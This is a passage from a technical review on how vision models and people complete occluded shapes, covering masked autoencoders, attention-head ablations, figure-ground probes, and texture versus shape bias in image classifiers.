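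The closest human evidence on preferences comes from priming experiments. Sekuler and colleagues found mainly global completion with similar figures, which is consistent with the original MAE's result on the cross. Kimchi's disc with four bumps primed both completions when it was visible, and the MAE's results on the lobed circle were also split fairly evenly. The match is loose because the priming experiments used different figures and measured response times.

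The original MAE favored global completion most strongly on the cross, which looks unlike human vision. People join edges most strongly when they line up exactly, as they do in the cross, so a model that weighed edges the same way should have been most likely to choose local completion there. The arm and the lobe differ in other ways that could explain this result, including their size and number of corners.

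The effect of occluder size is easier to test. Van Lier and colleagues found that people chose symmetry much less often when the occluder hid more of the shape. Li's team varied the width of the mask but reported only averages over all the versions. Breaking down the existing results by mask width would show whether the model also chooses symmetry less often when the mask is wider.

Even then, the displays would differ, because a missing patch is not a visible occluder and Li's figures are only schematic versions of Carrigan's. The simplest fix would be to show people Li's pictures, once with a missing patch and once with a visible occluder, and ask them to draw the rest.

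### What classification training does to an MAE

Most classifiers showed weak or inconsistent completion, but the MAE restored a missing arm. An earlier study from the same laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the training task is partly responsible for the difference. Li, Wen and colleagues examined activity inside MAEs as they processed Gestalt displays. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the activity varied, then coloured each part of the picture by its activity along those directions.

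In colour maps of activity in certain attention heads, the inside of a Kanizsa triangle had a different colour from the background when the notched discs lined up, but not when they were misaligned. Dots along a curve had much the same colour as the blank spaces between them, and squares close together shared a colour. When a border could belong to a convex or a concave shape, activity on the convex side resembled the activity that objects produce in photographs, although adding a margin around the image reversed this for one of three examples. The maps are suggestive, but the researchers chose which heads to show, and a shared colour means only that activity is similar along the chosen directions.

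The study's larger test presents a photograph with two scrambled versions of it, made by the Gram-matrix method. The task is to pick the odd one out. For a model, the researchers compare the three pictures' activations and choose the one least similar to the others. They also tested 32 people, who saw the three pictures together for 800 milliseconds and had two seconds in total to answer. Wen and colleagues had introduced this test in 2023 and reported these scores, where guessing would give about 33%:

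| Observer | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 85.5% |
| ViT-B trained as a classifier | 54.8% |
| ViT-B trained with DINO | 74.9% |
| ViT-B trained as an MAE | 93.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained as a classifier | 69.4% |

DINO is another training method that uses no category labels. The three ViT-B models have the same architecture, so the large differences between them must come from their training. In the 2025 study, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also scored much higher when trained as an MAE than when trained only to classify, and the MAE-trained version's activity separated objects from backgrounds across 1,495 photographs.

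Li, Wen and colleagues then found that training a model as a classifier after it had first learned without category labels lowered its score every time. A ConvNeXt trained this way scored 69.8%. Silencing all but the most active 20% of its units raised this to 94.6%. In vision transformers trained only as classifiers, some early layers scored almost 100% and later layers did progressively worse, whereas MAEs' scores stayed high throughout. The researchers suggest that classification puts little pressure on a network to keep information about how parts are arranged, since recognising the parts is often enough.

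That would help to explain why some classifiers respond to illusory or occluded shapes in early layers and lose the response later. However, being sensitive to scrambling is very different from completing an occluded shape. Synthesis changes more than the arrangement of parts, and an MAE, which learns to predict pixels, might respond to slight flaws in the scrambled pictures that don't affect a classifier. The MAE's advantage over people also means little, because people had to take in three pictures in under a second. The 2025 study describes the link between its test and the Gestalt effects as correlational. The scrambling test and the cross experiment both come from this laboratory, but its researchers have not reported how their MAE completes the cross after classification training, which would directly connect the two lines of work.

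### Encoder, decoder and attention heads

Texform training could have changed how the encoder represents the visible part of the cross or how the decoder uses that representation. Li and colleagues tried to separate these by exchanging encoders and decoders between their two retrained models. They measured the result with the preference score P, which runs from −1 for the local answer to 1 for the global one:

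| | Decoder trained on photographs | Decoder trained on texforms |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on photographs | 0.831 | −0.589 |
| Encoder trained on texforms | −0.974 | −0.953 |

Only the photograph encoder paired with the photograph decoder preferred the fourth arm. The photograph encoder still produced a faint arm when paired with the texform decoder, so some of the information about the arm reached the decoder. Neither decoder restored the arm when paired with the texform encoder.

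This result may not show that both halves of an MAE contribute to global completion, because the two halves learn to work together. After 500 passes of separate training, a decoder may be unable to use the output of another model's encoder properly, whatever either half has learned about symmetry. Li's team acknowledge this. A useful control would be to swap halves between two models trained separately on photographs. If the arm disappeared there too, the mismatch alone could explain the result.

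The researchers also ranked the decoder's 128 attention heads (eight layers of 16) by importance. For each head, they ran the model on an aligned contour and a disrupted one, then copied the head's output from one run into the other. A head ranked highly if its output from the aligned run improved the reconstruction of the disrupted contour and its output from the disrupted run worsened that of the aligned one.

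After ranking the heads on 24 displays, they switched off the highest-ranked ones and tested the model on 40 new displays:

| Heads switched off | Reconstruction error (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.96 |
| 1 | 60.37 |
| 4 | 70.15 |
| 8 | 74.41 |
| 16 | 77.34 |
| 24 | 79.02 |
| 32 | 80.68 |
| None, with a disrupted contour | 81.69 |

Disrupting the contour raised the error by about 0.026. Switching off four heads raised it by 0.014, more than half as much, and switching off 32 had almost the same effect as the disruption. This evidence is more convincing because the test used new displays, so the ranking could not simply reflect quirks of the first 24. It is less clear that the heads are specific to contours. Switching off a quarter of the decoder might damage any reconstruction, and the researchers compared the chosen heads with random ones only for the curved Kanizsa squares. Switching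 off the chosen heads generally had a larger effect there, but the heads were ranked and tested on the same figures.

Finally, Li's team switched off each head in turn and measured the effect on different tasks. The heads ranked in nearly the same order on two measures of accuracy on the Kanizsa squares, F1 and distance from the expected contour, and 15 of the top 16 heads were the same. None of the top 16 heads for the contour task were in the top 16 for either measure, and only two were in the top 16 for the preference for global completion on the conflict figures. That overlap is no greater than chance, since two random sets of 16 from 128 heads would share two on average.

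The same heads did not appear near the top each time, which suggests that no single group handles completion in general. Separate groups for edge continuation and symmetry would fit the results better, but the results could also come from differences in the size and position of the gaps or in how each task is scored. Even on the same Kanizsa squares, the heads that most affected an edge's strength were mostly different from those that most affected its position.

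## Which parts of a transformer carry continuity, convexity and symmetry

Besides Li and colleagues' work on decoder heads, three studies from 2026 looked inside vision transformers for continuity (edges that carry on from one patch to the next), convexity and symmetry. None used a visible occluder, so their results are only indirect evidence about the cross.

### How attention passes information between patches

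A vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of numbers, its representation, and updates that list layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes three shorter lists from every patch's representation: a query, a key and a value. To update a patch, the head multiplies the patch's query by each patch's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then scales the scores, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. If there were only two patches, with scaled scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The layer adds the results from all its heads to the patch's existing representation.

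An attention score is high when a query and a key have similar patterns of numbers. For this reason, *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (Mehrani and Tsotsos, 2023) argued that attention groups patches by similarity. On this account, each layer moves a patch's representation towards those of patches that already resemble it.

They tested several families of transformers on images with four rows of small shapes. Alternate rows differed in hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. For each number in the attention output, they calculated

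grouping index = |A1 − A2| / (A1 + A2)

A1 and A2 are the average outputs for the two groups of shapes. For example, averages of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5. In a standard vision transformer, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer for all six features, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer.

The index can't be negative, so even random differences raise it above 0. It can also be high without any grouping, because a head that only copied each patch's own colour would give different outputs for red and green shapes. The experiment didn't test continuity or symmetry.

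Attention can in principle do more than match similar patches, because a head computes queries and keys with different learned weights. A head could learn to connect a patch containing a horizontal edge with the patch to its right, whether or not they look alike. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) found that in many vision transformers, the early layers attend more to similar patches than the later layers do.

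*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates what a patch contains from where it is. Some heads mainly match content with content, some match position with position, and others combine the two. An attention map does not show which kind of matching a head does. Continuing an edge should require both content and position, since a horizontal edge continues to the left or right but not above.

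### Whether two patches belong to the same object

A linear probe, the simple readout used in many of the experiments on classifiers, works on one representation at a time. To find out whether a model represents two patches as parts of the same object, researchers can use a quadratic probe, which combines the numbers from both:

probability of same object = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here x and y are the two representations, W contains a learned weight for every pair of numbers, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1.

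In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on photographs of scenes. Always answering "different objects" would have been right 72.6% of the time. Probe accuracy was 90.2% with DINOv2-Large, 84.2% with a supervised classifier, 82.9% with CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions) and only 76.3% with an MAE.

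The researchers also made a picture with two identical red cars. The middle layers of DINOv2-Large distinguished the cars fairly well, while later layers increasingly represented them as one object. The probe was therefore detecting more than the category "car", at least in the middle layers.

It is still unclear how the model identifies which patches belong to the same object. In a photograph, such patches often share a colour or texture and lie close together, so a high score could come from similarity and proximity alone.

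### Continuity between neighbouring patches

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tried to isolate continuity by using plain shapes. Each image contained two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart. They trained a quadratic probe to tell whether two patches came from the same blob. Colour and shape could not help the probe, and the small gap made distance a less reliable clue.

They then tested the probe on two kinds of scrambled image. In one, they rotated each patch of a blob by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Rotation changes nothing inside a plain blob, but it breaks up the outline. In the other, they shuffled the patches of each blob among the positions that the blob occupied. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of open curves. This table shows the highest accuracy in any layer, using the better result of the two scrambled versions:

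| Model | Whole blobs | Scrambled blobs | Whole curves | Scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Classifier, 16-pixel patches | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Classifier, 32-pixel patches | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
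| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

Scrambling lowered every model's accuracy slightly. Always giving the more common answer for the blobs would have been right 50.1% of the time, and the MAE's probe kept about three quarters of its advantage over that baseline when the outline was broken. The probe therefore relied mostly on something other than continuity, probably proximity.

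Even the drop may overstate the role of continuity, because the probe was trained on whole shapes, not scrambled ones. Scrambling also breaks a blob's closed outline, but the similar result with open curves suggests that the loss of closure isn't the main reason for the drop.

The MAE had the best score on blobs and the worst on photographs. The two studies used MAEs of different sizes, but a more likely reason is that the tasks differ. A blob is one colour with one outline, whereas a person in a photograph has a face, a shirt and shoes, which a model may have to recognise in order to group them. A model can therefore follow outlines well but represent whole objects poorly, or at least in a form that this probe can't read.

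### Heads that follow an outline

To find out which heads carry continuity, Tartaglini and Lepori took an image with a single blob, picked one patch on its border and slid the contents of that patch out of line with its neighbours. At displacement t = 0, the outline ran smoothly through all of them. At each step, they measured the strongest attention from the neighbouring border patches to the moved one, then repeated the measurement with the moved patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees. The sensitivity index is the ratio of the two:

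S(t) = attention to the patch / attention to the rotated patch

If a neighbour gives 40% of its attention to the aligned patch and 5% to the rotated one, S(0) is 40/5, or 8. Any ratio below 1 is set to 1.

In every trained model, some heads had a high index at t = 0 that fell as the patch moved out of line. Most of these heads were in the first four layers. The same heads tended to score highly on blobs, curves and objects from ImageNet photographs, with an average correlation of 0.66 between pairs of image sets, so they are unlikely to be responding only to some quirk of the blobs.

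Two untrained models had an index of 1 everywhere except in the first layer. A raised index in that layer can evidently come from the pixels and the architecture without learning, so the heads in the next few layers are more convincing. The ratio also doesn't measure how much attention is involved. A head that gives 0.8% of its attention to the aligned patch and 0.1% to the rotated one also has an index of 8.

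Tartaglini and Lepori next used ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see what changes. They chose mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average so that later layers still receive fairly normal input. For each layer they probed, they ablated the five earlier heads with the highest index. They then calculated selectivity by subtracting the loss of accuracy on scrambled shapes from the loss on whole ones. For example, a loss of 8 points on whole shapes and 3 on scrambled ones would give a selectivity of 5.

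Each model had at least one layer where ablating these heads lowered the probe's accuracy more on whole shapes than on scrambled ones. That comparison alone is weak, because accuracy on whole shapes starts higher and can fall further. So the researchers also ablated 20 random sets of heads for each layer, matched for how many heads came from each earlier layer. The continuity heads were typically more selective than the random ones in at least one layer per model. With about a dozen layers, this could easily happen in one of them by chance. But many models had far more than five plausible continuity heads, so some random sets probably included a few, which would have made the difference look smaller. Tartaglini and Lepori call the ablation results positive but "somewhat preliminary", which seems right.

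These heads link adjacent patches, but in the cross, the rectangle separates the two stretches of edge by several patches. A chain of such heads might follow the edge up to the rectangle and stop there. To test the heads on relatable edges, researchers would have to hide the patches between two stretches of outline and measure attention across the gap.

### A notch that BEiT fills in

Li, Wen and colleagues reported signs of a preference for convex shapes in the activity of MAEs. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, looked for the source of this preference in BEiT, another vision transformer trained to fill in missing patches. In their experiment, the model produces a shape. BEiT chooses a code for each missing patch from a fixed list instead of predicting pixels, and each code stands for a small piece of visual content.

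The researchers generated 10,000 images of black darts on white, varying the darts' position, orientation, size and angle. A dart is a four-sided shape with one corner pointing inwards, like a simple arrowhead. In each image, they masked the patches over the notch. BEiT favoured filling the gap with black, which makes a solid, convex triangle, over filling it with white, which preserves the dart.

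They used logit attribution to trace this preference to individual heads. A logit is the raw score that a model gives an option before it converts the scores into probabilities. Each layer adds its heads' outputs to a patch's representation, and the final scores depend on the total. Researchers can therefore multiply one head's output by the weights that produce the scores and see how much it contributes to each option:

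attribution = contribution to black codes − contribution to white codes

If a head adds 0.5 to the score for black and 0.2 to the score for white, its attribution is 0.3 in favour of the triangle.

Arnold and Gröbner added up the contributions layer by layer and found almost no preference until the last layer, where the total moved towards the triangle by an amount that varied a lot between darts. Most heads in the early layers contributed next to nothing, but L0H9, a head in the first layer (numbering starts at zero), made a small, consistent contribution towards the triangle. Some later heads moved the total towards the triangle and others, including L9H6, moved it towards the notch.

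Attribution counts only a head's direct contribution to the final scores. Later layers also use L0H9's output and could amplify or reverse its effect. To measure the full effect, the researchers multiplied the head's output by various numbers between −2 and 2. When they multiplied it by 0.3, BEiT's predictions shifted from closer to the triangle to closer to the dart, and the notch reappeared in the example they show.

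L0H9 affects what BEiT draws in these images, but it is much less certain that the head carries convexity. In every image, the convex answer was black and the concave answer was white, so a head that made black more likely anywhere would produce the same attribution and scaling results. One check would be to repeat the test with white darts on a black background. Another would be to mask a patch of background far from any notch in the original images and see whether L0H9 still makes black more likely there.

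The triangle is also the simpler shape, with three sides instead of four, so a preference for simplicity would produce the same filling. The notch's two edges run along the border of the masked region, where masking whole patches can hide much of them, leaving less visible evidence against the triangle that BEiT draws.

The choice of head and scale is another problem. Arnold and Gröbner tried several heads at 41 settings each and describe the results for one head at a scale of 0.3. They report that the predictions shifted, but not how many darts were filled differently. All later layers depend on the first, so turning down other heads in the first layer might also disturb the filling. Comparing L0H9 with those heads would show whether it is special. They also tested only one model.

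### Convexity and symmetry in 25 models

In *Vision Transformers Learn Gestalt-Like Figure-Ground Cues from Natural Images*, Tangemann, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested many more models but did not intervene in them. They trained linear probes to tell whether a patch belonged to the figure (the object) or the ground (the background). The figure always covered half the image and both regions had random textures, so only the shape of the regions distinguished figure from ground.

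There were three kinds of image. In the surroundedness images, the figure was a shape with background all round it. In the convexity images, a curved line divided the image in two, and the side that bulged outwards counted as the figure. In the symmetry images, curved borders divided the image into four columns, and the mirror-symmetric columns counted as the figure.

The researchers left out every patch that contained part of a border. The remaining patches showed just texture or plain colour, so the probe could succeed only if the model had brought in information about the region's shape from elsewhere in the image.

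| Model | Surrounded | Convex | Symmetric, plain colours | Symmetric, textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | 99.9% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| BEiT-3-L | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 63.7% |
| MAE-L | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 62.8% |
| CLIP-L | 99.8% | 96.0% | 92.1% | 56.0% |
| FlexiViT-B | 98.6% | 91.4% | 73.0% | 50.9% |

Probes could easily read surroundedness and convexity from all 25 models. Swapping the two textures made almost no difference, so the probes were not relying on texture. They could also easily read symmetry from the best models, but only when each region was a single colour. With textured regions, accuracy on symmetry never exceeded 64%. The paper reports that no model beat its baseline with textured regions, although its detailed results show small gains for most models.

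Tangemann and colleagues suspect that texture interferes with how the models process borders. They also point out that a more powerful probe might find symmetry where a linear one fails. So the linear probe's failure doesn't prove that the models ignore symmetry in textured images.

These probes learned from labelled examples of each cue. A probe that can pick out the convex side shows that the model represents which side is convex, not that it treats that side as the object. To test this, the researchers trained other probes to find the main object in photographs and then applied them unchanged to the artificial images. They scored each probe by how much it improved on a baseline that knew only where in the image figures tend to be:

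score = 1 − (probe's error / baseline's error)

A confident wrong answer increases the error more than a hesitant one. An error of 0.15 against a baseline of 0.6 would score 75%.

On surrounded shapes, the photograph probes scored between 36% and 93%. On convex regions, the best model scored 65% and the MAE-L scored 24%, compared with 85% for its specially trained probe. One model did slightly worse than the baseline. In several models, the features that mark an object in a photograph also respond to a bare convex region, though usually much less strongly than to a surrounded one. This test left out symmetry because the probes did so badly on textured columns. There is no comparable evidence that any of these models uses symmetry to decide what is an object.

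### From a readable cue to a completed shape

Probes could decode all three cues from masked autoencoders (MAEs), at least when the symmetric regions had plain colours. For the cross, continuity and convexity support completion with a straight edge, while symmetry supports a fourth arm. If a model represents all three cues, probing for them can't predict which shape the model will draw, because that depends on how its later layers weight the cues.

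Both halves of each symmetric region were also visible in the columns, so the model only had to detect that they matched. To restore the arm of the cross, it must use the visible half to work out what is missing.

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, so Li, Salehi and colleagues tested whether DINOv2-Large uses information about object binding. They took the part of each patch's representation that their probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches in layer 18. They then trained new readouts to outline individual objects. Shuffling reduced the overlap between the readouts' outlines and the true ones from 35.1% to 28.2%. The model's error on its own training task also rose, from 0.618 to 0.675, which is better evidence that the model uses the information, because no new readout was involved. But the shuffled part may also have contained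 other information, and the researchers say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

Interventions on heads have a similar weakness, because switching off a head can also damage completion in general. A head's role is clearer if switching it off changes one kind of completion but not others. Even then, the cue may be spread over many heads, each contributing only a little. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* points out that studying heads one at a time may give an incomplete picture if information is distributed this way.

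The two MAEs that Li and colleagues retrained would allow a more direct test. The copy trained on scrambled images no longer drew the cross's fourth arm. Probing its encoder would show whether it still represented symmetry but had stopped using it, or no longer represented it at all. In the copy trained on photographs, researchers could ablate the encoder's continuity heads and measure the effect on the cross and the curved Kanizsa squares. If those heads serve edge continuation, the sides of the squares should break up while the fourth arm remains. If the arm disappears too, either the heads do more than follow edges or the model needs those edges to detect the symmetry.

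## Whether texture, local shape or shortcuts explain the errors

Most image classifiers respond weakly or inconsistently to the hidden part of an object, even though probes can find continuity, convexity and symmetry in some vision transformers. One explanation is that classifiers rely on surface texture and make little use of shape. Another is that they use only small pieces of shape, such as a corner or a stretch of curve, and ignore how the pieces fit together. A third is that classification training rewards any rule that gives the right label, so networks learn easy rules that don't require whole shapes. None of the experiments behind these explanations used an occluder.

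### Cats with elephant skin

Networks could classify pictures that kept an object's texture but not its overall shape, and they did poorly on sketches. These results fitted badly with the view, common in the mid-2010s, that a CNN combines edges into parts and parts into whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) began by comparing people and networks on silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse, but they had trained on photographs, so the drawings may have been too unfamiliar.

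The researchers therefore made pictures in which shape and texture indicated different categories. They used style transfer, in which a program gives one picture the texture of another but keeps the first picture's contours. When shown a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

There were 1,280 of these pictures, made from objects and textures that all four test networks had classified correctly on their own. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit feedback in the brain, and chose one of 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither cue. The researchers then calculated

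shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a classifier gives the shape category for 20 of 100 pictures, the texture category for 60 and some other category for 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. A classifier has a texture bias if it gives the texture category more often than the shape category.

| Observer | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
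| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

To test whether networks could learn to use shape instead, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so a network with this architecture does not have to rely more on texture than on shape.

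Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, however, puts little pressure on a network to use more than small patches. A BagNet limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. When both networks were trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the BagNet's score fell to 10.0% and ResNet-50's to 79.0%. The BagNet results show how well a network can do with small patches alone, but they don't establish how ResNet-50 reaches its answers.

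### Problems with the conflict pictures

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test with conflict pictures pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. The "texture" of a clock or a chair contains colours and pieces of outline, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised small clock shapes. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture category takes up more of the picture than the shape category. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects.

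The icons may have influenced some answers, but they are unlikely to explain a preference of 96%. The evidence that the background matters is stronger. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 networks on conflict pictures with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose substantially in a wide range of networks, about as much as it would have with training on repainted pictures. The networks had not changed, so part of their texture bias came from the pictures.

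An earlier experiment with plain backgrounds gave a less one-sided result. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19 gave the texture category a higher probability than the shape category for 23 pictures, and the reverse for 17. It favoured shape for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

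But VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for only five pictures and the texture for only four. For example, it called an airplane with otter fur a hatchet. The network used both cues badly here, and a network's preference between two cues is little evidence of how well it uses either one.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when a cue is weakened or removed, instead of making it choose between cues. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey.

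Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written category names, with no icons. The table shows accuracy on the changed pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
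| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A ResNet-50 with basic training did fairly well on images with much of the texture removed, but very badly on images cut into small, shuffled pieces. A newer training method, with more varied pictures and a longer schedule, more than doubled the network's score on the shuffled images. Some networks with recent training, including EfficientNet, still did badly, so better training does not always help.

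The figures of 80% and 28% do not fairly measure how much each cue matters, because the methods removed the two cues unequally. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where unrelated pieces meet, and the finer grid adds more of them. The researchers acknowledge both the incomplete removal and the added edges.

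The scoring was also stricter for networks. A network's answer counted only if its probability was above 50%, whereas people only had to choose a category. When the researchers counted a network's top choice instead, the basic ResNet-50's score with small pieces rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, almost the same as people's.

These results count against the texture explanation more than against the conflict experiment, because a network can follow texture when it contradicts shape and still recognize objects when the texture is faint. But a standard CNN's accuracy drops sharply when an image is cut into small pieces and shuffled. That drop is hard to explain if the network uses almost nothing but texture, since shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact.

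People also kept 97% of their accuracy when the pieces of the 3-by-3 grid were out of order. Evidently, even people rarely need an object's overall shape to name it in a photograph, though a silhouette offers far fewer other cues.

### The right pieces in the wrong places

With plain silhouettes, Baker and colleagues found a much larger difference between people and networks. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five answers for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, which it could not have done from texture alone. Its errors suggested that it was using small parts of the outline. For example, it gave a high probability to "warplane" for a bear whose outline was mostly straight segments.

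To test this, the researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and rearranged their parts. The right label was still among the network's top five for five of them. People who saw the rearranged shapes for one second named only 28% of them on average. The researchers then kept the overall shapes but gave them sawtooth edges. People named 92% of these, but VGG-19 recognised none.

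This contrast comes from only six shapes, which the researchers had chosen because the network got them right. VGG-19 often labelled the sawtooth-edged versions as curly-haired dogs, so the edges may have acted as a misleading texture as well as hiding the original contours.

In 2022, Baker and James Elder, a vision scientist at York University in Canada, used a subtler change. They cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. According to YFile, York's news site, these "Frankenstein" shapes confused people but not the networks. Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip doesn't change symmetrical shapes and that silhouettes can hide subtle differences in how parts are arranged. These limitations make the test less sensitive, but they don't explain why people noticed the change and the networks did not.

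### Circles made of corners

A network might represent the arrangement of an object's parts but give it little weight when choosing a label. Baker, Lu and colleagues, in *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), tested for this by retraining networks on a task with just two categories, circles and squares.

They trained AlexNet on ordinary outlines of squares and circles, adjusting only the connections to the final layer in one version and the whole network in another. They then tested both versions on squares made of little semicircles and circles made of little corners, each in large and small sizes. Both versions classified six of the eight figures by their small elements. The two exceptions were small circles made of corners, which the network may have treated as slightly rough curves. VGG-19, with only its final connections retrained, showed the same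 pattern.

In training, the elements and the overall shape had always matched, so AlexNet could have relied on either cue. The researchers next trained it on circles and squares made of straight lines, squiggles, clouds or stars. Any of these elements could appear in either shape, so AlexNet could no longer use them to tell the shapes apart. After this training, it classified six of the eight conflict figures by their overall shape.

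Further tests cast doubt on that apparent success. When the researchers broke four of these figures into disconnected fragments, the network gave the same answers with about the same confidence. It also classified a circle made of fewer, larger corners as a square. With short lines at random tilts along the outline, it was right only 59% of the time and called nearly everything a circle.

The researchers conclude that the network had switched to using larger pieces of outline but still did not represent how they fitted together. The fragment test is weaker support for this than it seems, because a network with only two possible answers should probably still choose "circle" for pieces of a circle, even if it detects that they have moved. The researchers also found no reliable change in the raw scores that the network converts to probabilities, but with only four figures they could easily have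 missed a moderate one.

They also retrained a ResNet-50 previously trained on Geirhos's repainted pictures. It classified almost everything as a circle, including a rectangle with extra corners attached. Despite its higher shape bias, it had not learned to recognize a square by its overall shape.

### One set of pieces, two animals

The Configural Shape Score measures more directly whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. Doshi and colleagues calculated it with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the same pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

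To make a pair, a program starts with random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, an image generator estimates how to make the current picture look more like the first animal. The program then rearranges the picture's pieces, gets a second estimate for the other animal and puts that estimate back into the original order. Combining the two estimates gradually produces pieces that show the first animal in one arrangement and the second animal in the other.

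The 72 pairs were drawn from nine animal categories. A network's score is the share of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. A network that recognised exactly one animal in every pair would name half of the pictures correctly but score 0. Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Category labels | 41.4% | 2.8% |
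| BagNet-33 | Category labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | No labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching pictures with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 models came close to the human score. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP scored more than three times as high on the anagrams. The BagNets stayed close to chance, which suggests that features where neighbouring pieces meet are not enough to identify the animals.

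Low scores can have causes other than difficulty with arrangement, because the score requires two correct answers. A network that named each picture correctly 49% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 24%. The anagrams look like paintings in black, so networks trained only on ImageNet photographs may find all of them hard. The researchers reply that even low-scoring models can recognise single anagram pictures, but this doesn't rule out that the style makes them less accurate.

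Comparing the models' internal representations helps because it does not depend on how many animals they name correctly. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with text, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar representations. By the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference, and two wolves made from different pieces had more similar representations than a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. Throughout ResNet-50, which scored 16.7%, sharing pieces affected similarity more than showing the same animal did.

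### Why more shape bias may not help

The anagrams also show why a high shape bias can be misleading. Doshi and colleagues examined three ways to raise it: training on repainted pictures, training on pictures altered to fool the network, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. All three raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score.

A network can raise its shape bias just by using texture less. Doshi's team used a corrected version of the measure that also takes account of how many shapes the network recognises:

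corrected shape bias = √(shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)) × √(shape answers / all pictures)

For the network with 20 shape answers and 60 texture answers in 100 pictures, the corrected measure is about 22%, close to the ordinary 25%. If the network gave only 2 shape answers and 6 texture answers, the ordinary measure would still be 25%, but the corrected one would be about 7%. Even the corrected measure correlated only 0.64 with the Configural Shape Score, and it cannot distinguish a network that uses the whole outline of a cat from one that recognises an ear.

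The Configural Shape Score was more closely related to four other tests:

| Test | Correlation with Configural Shape Score | Correlation with corrected shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy pictures | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Use of the object and not the background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Use of phase, which largely determines where edges fall | 0.73 | 0.52 |
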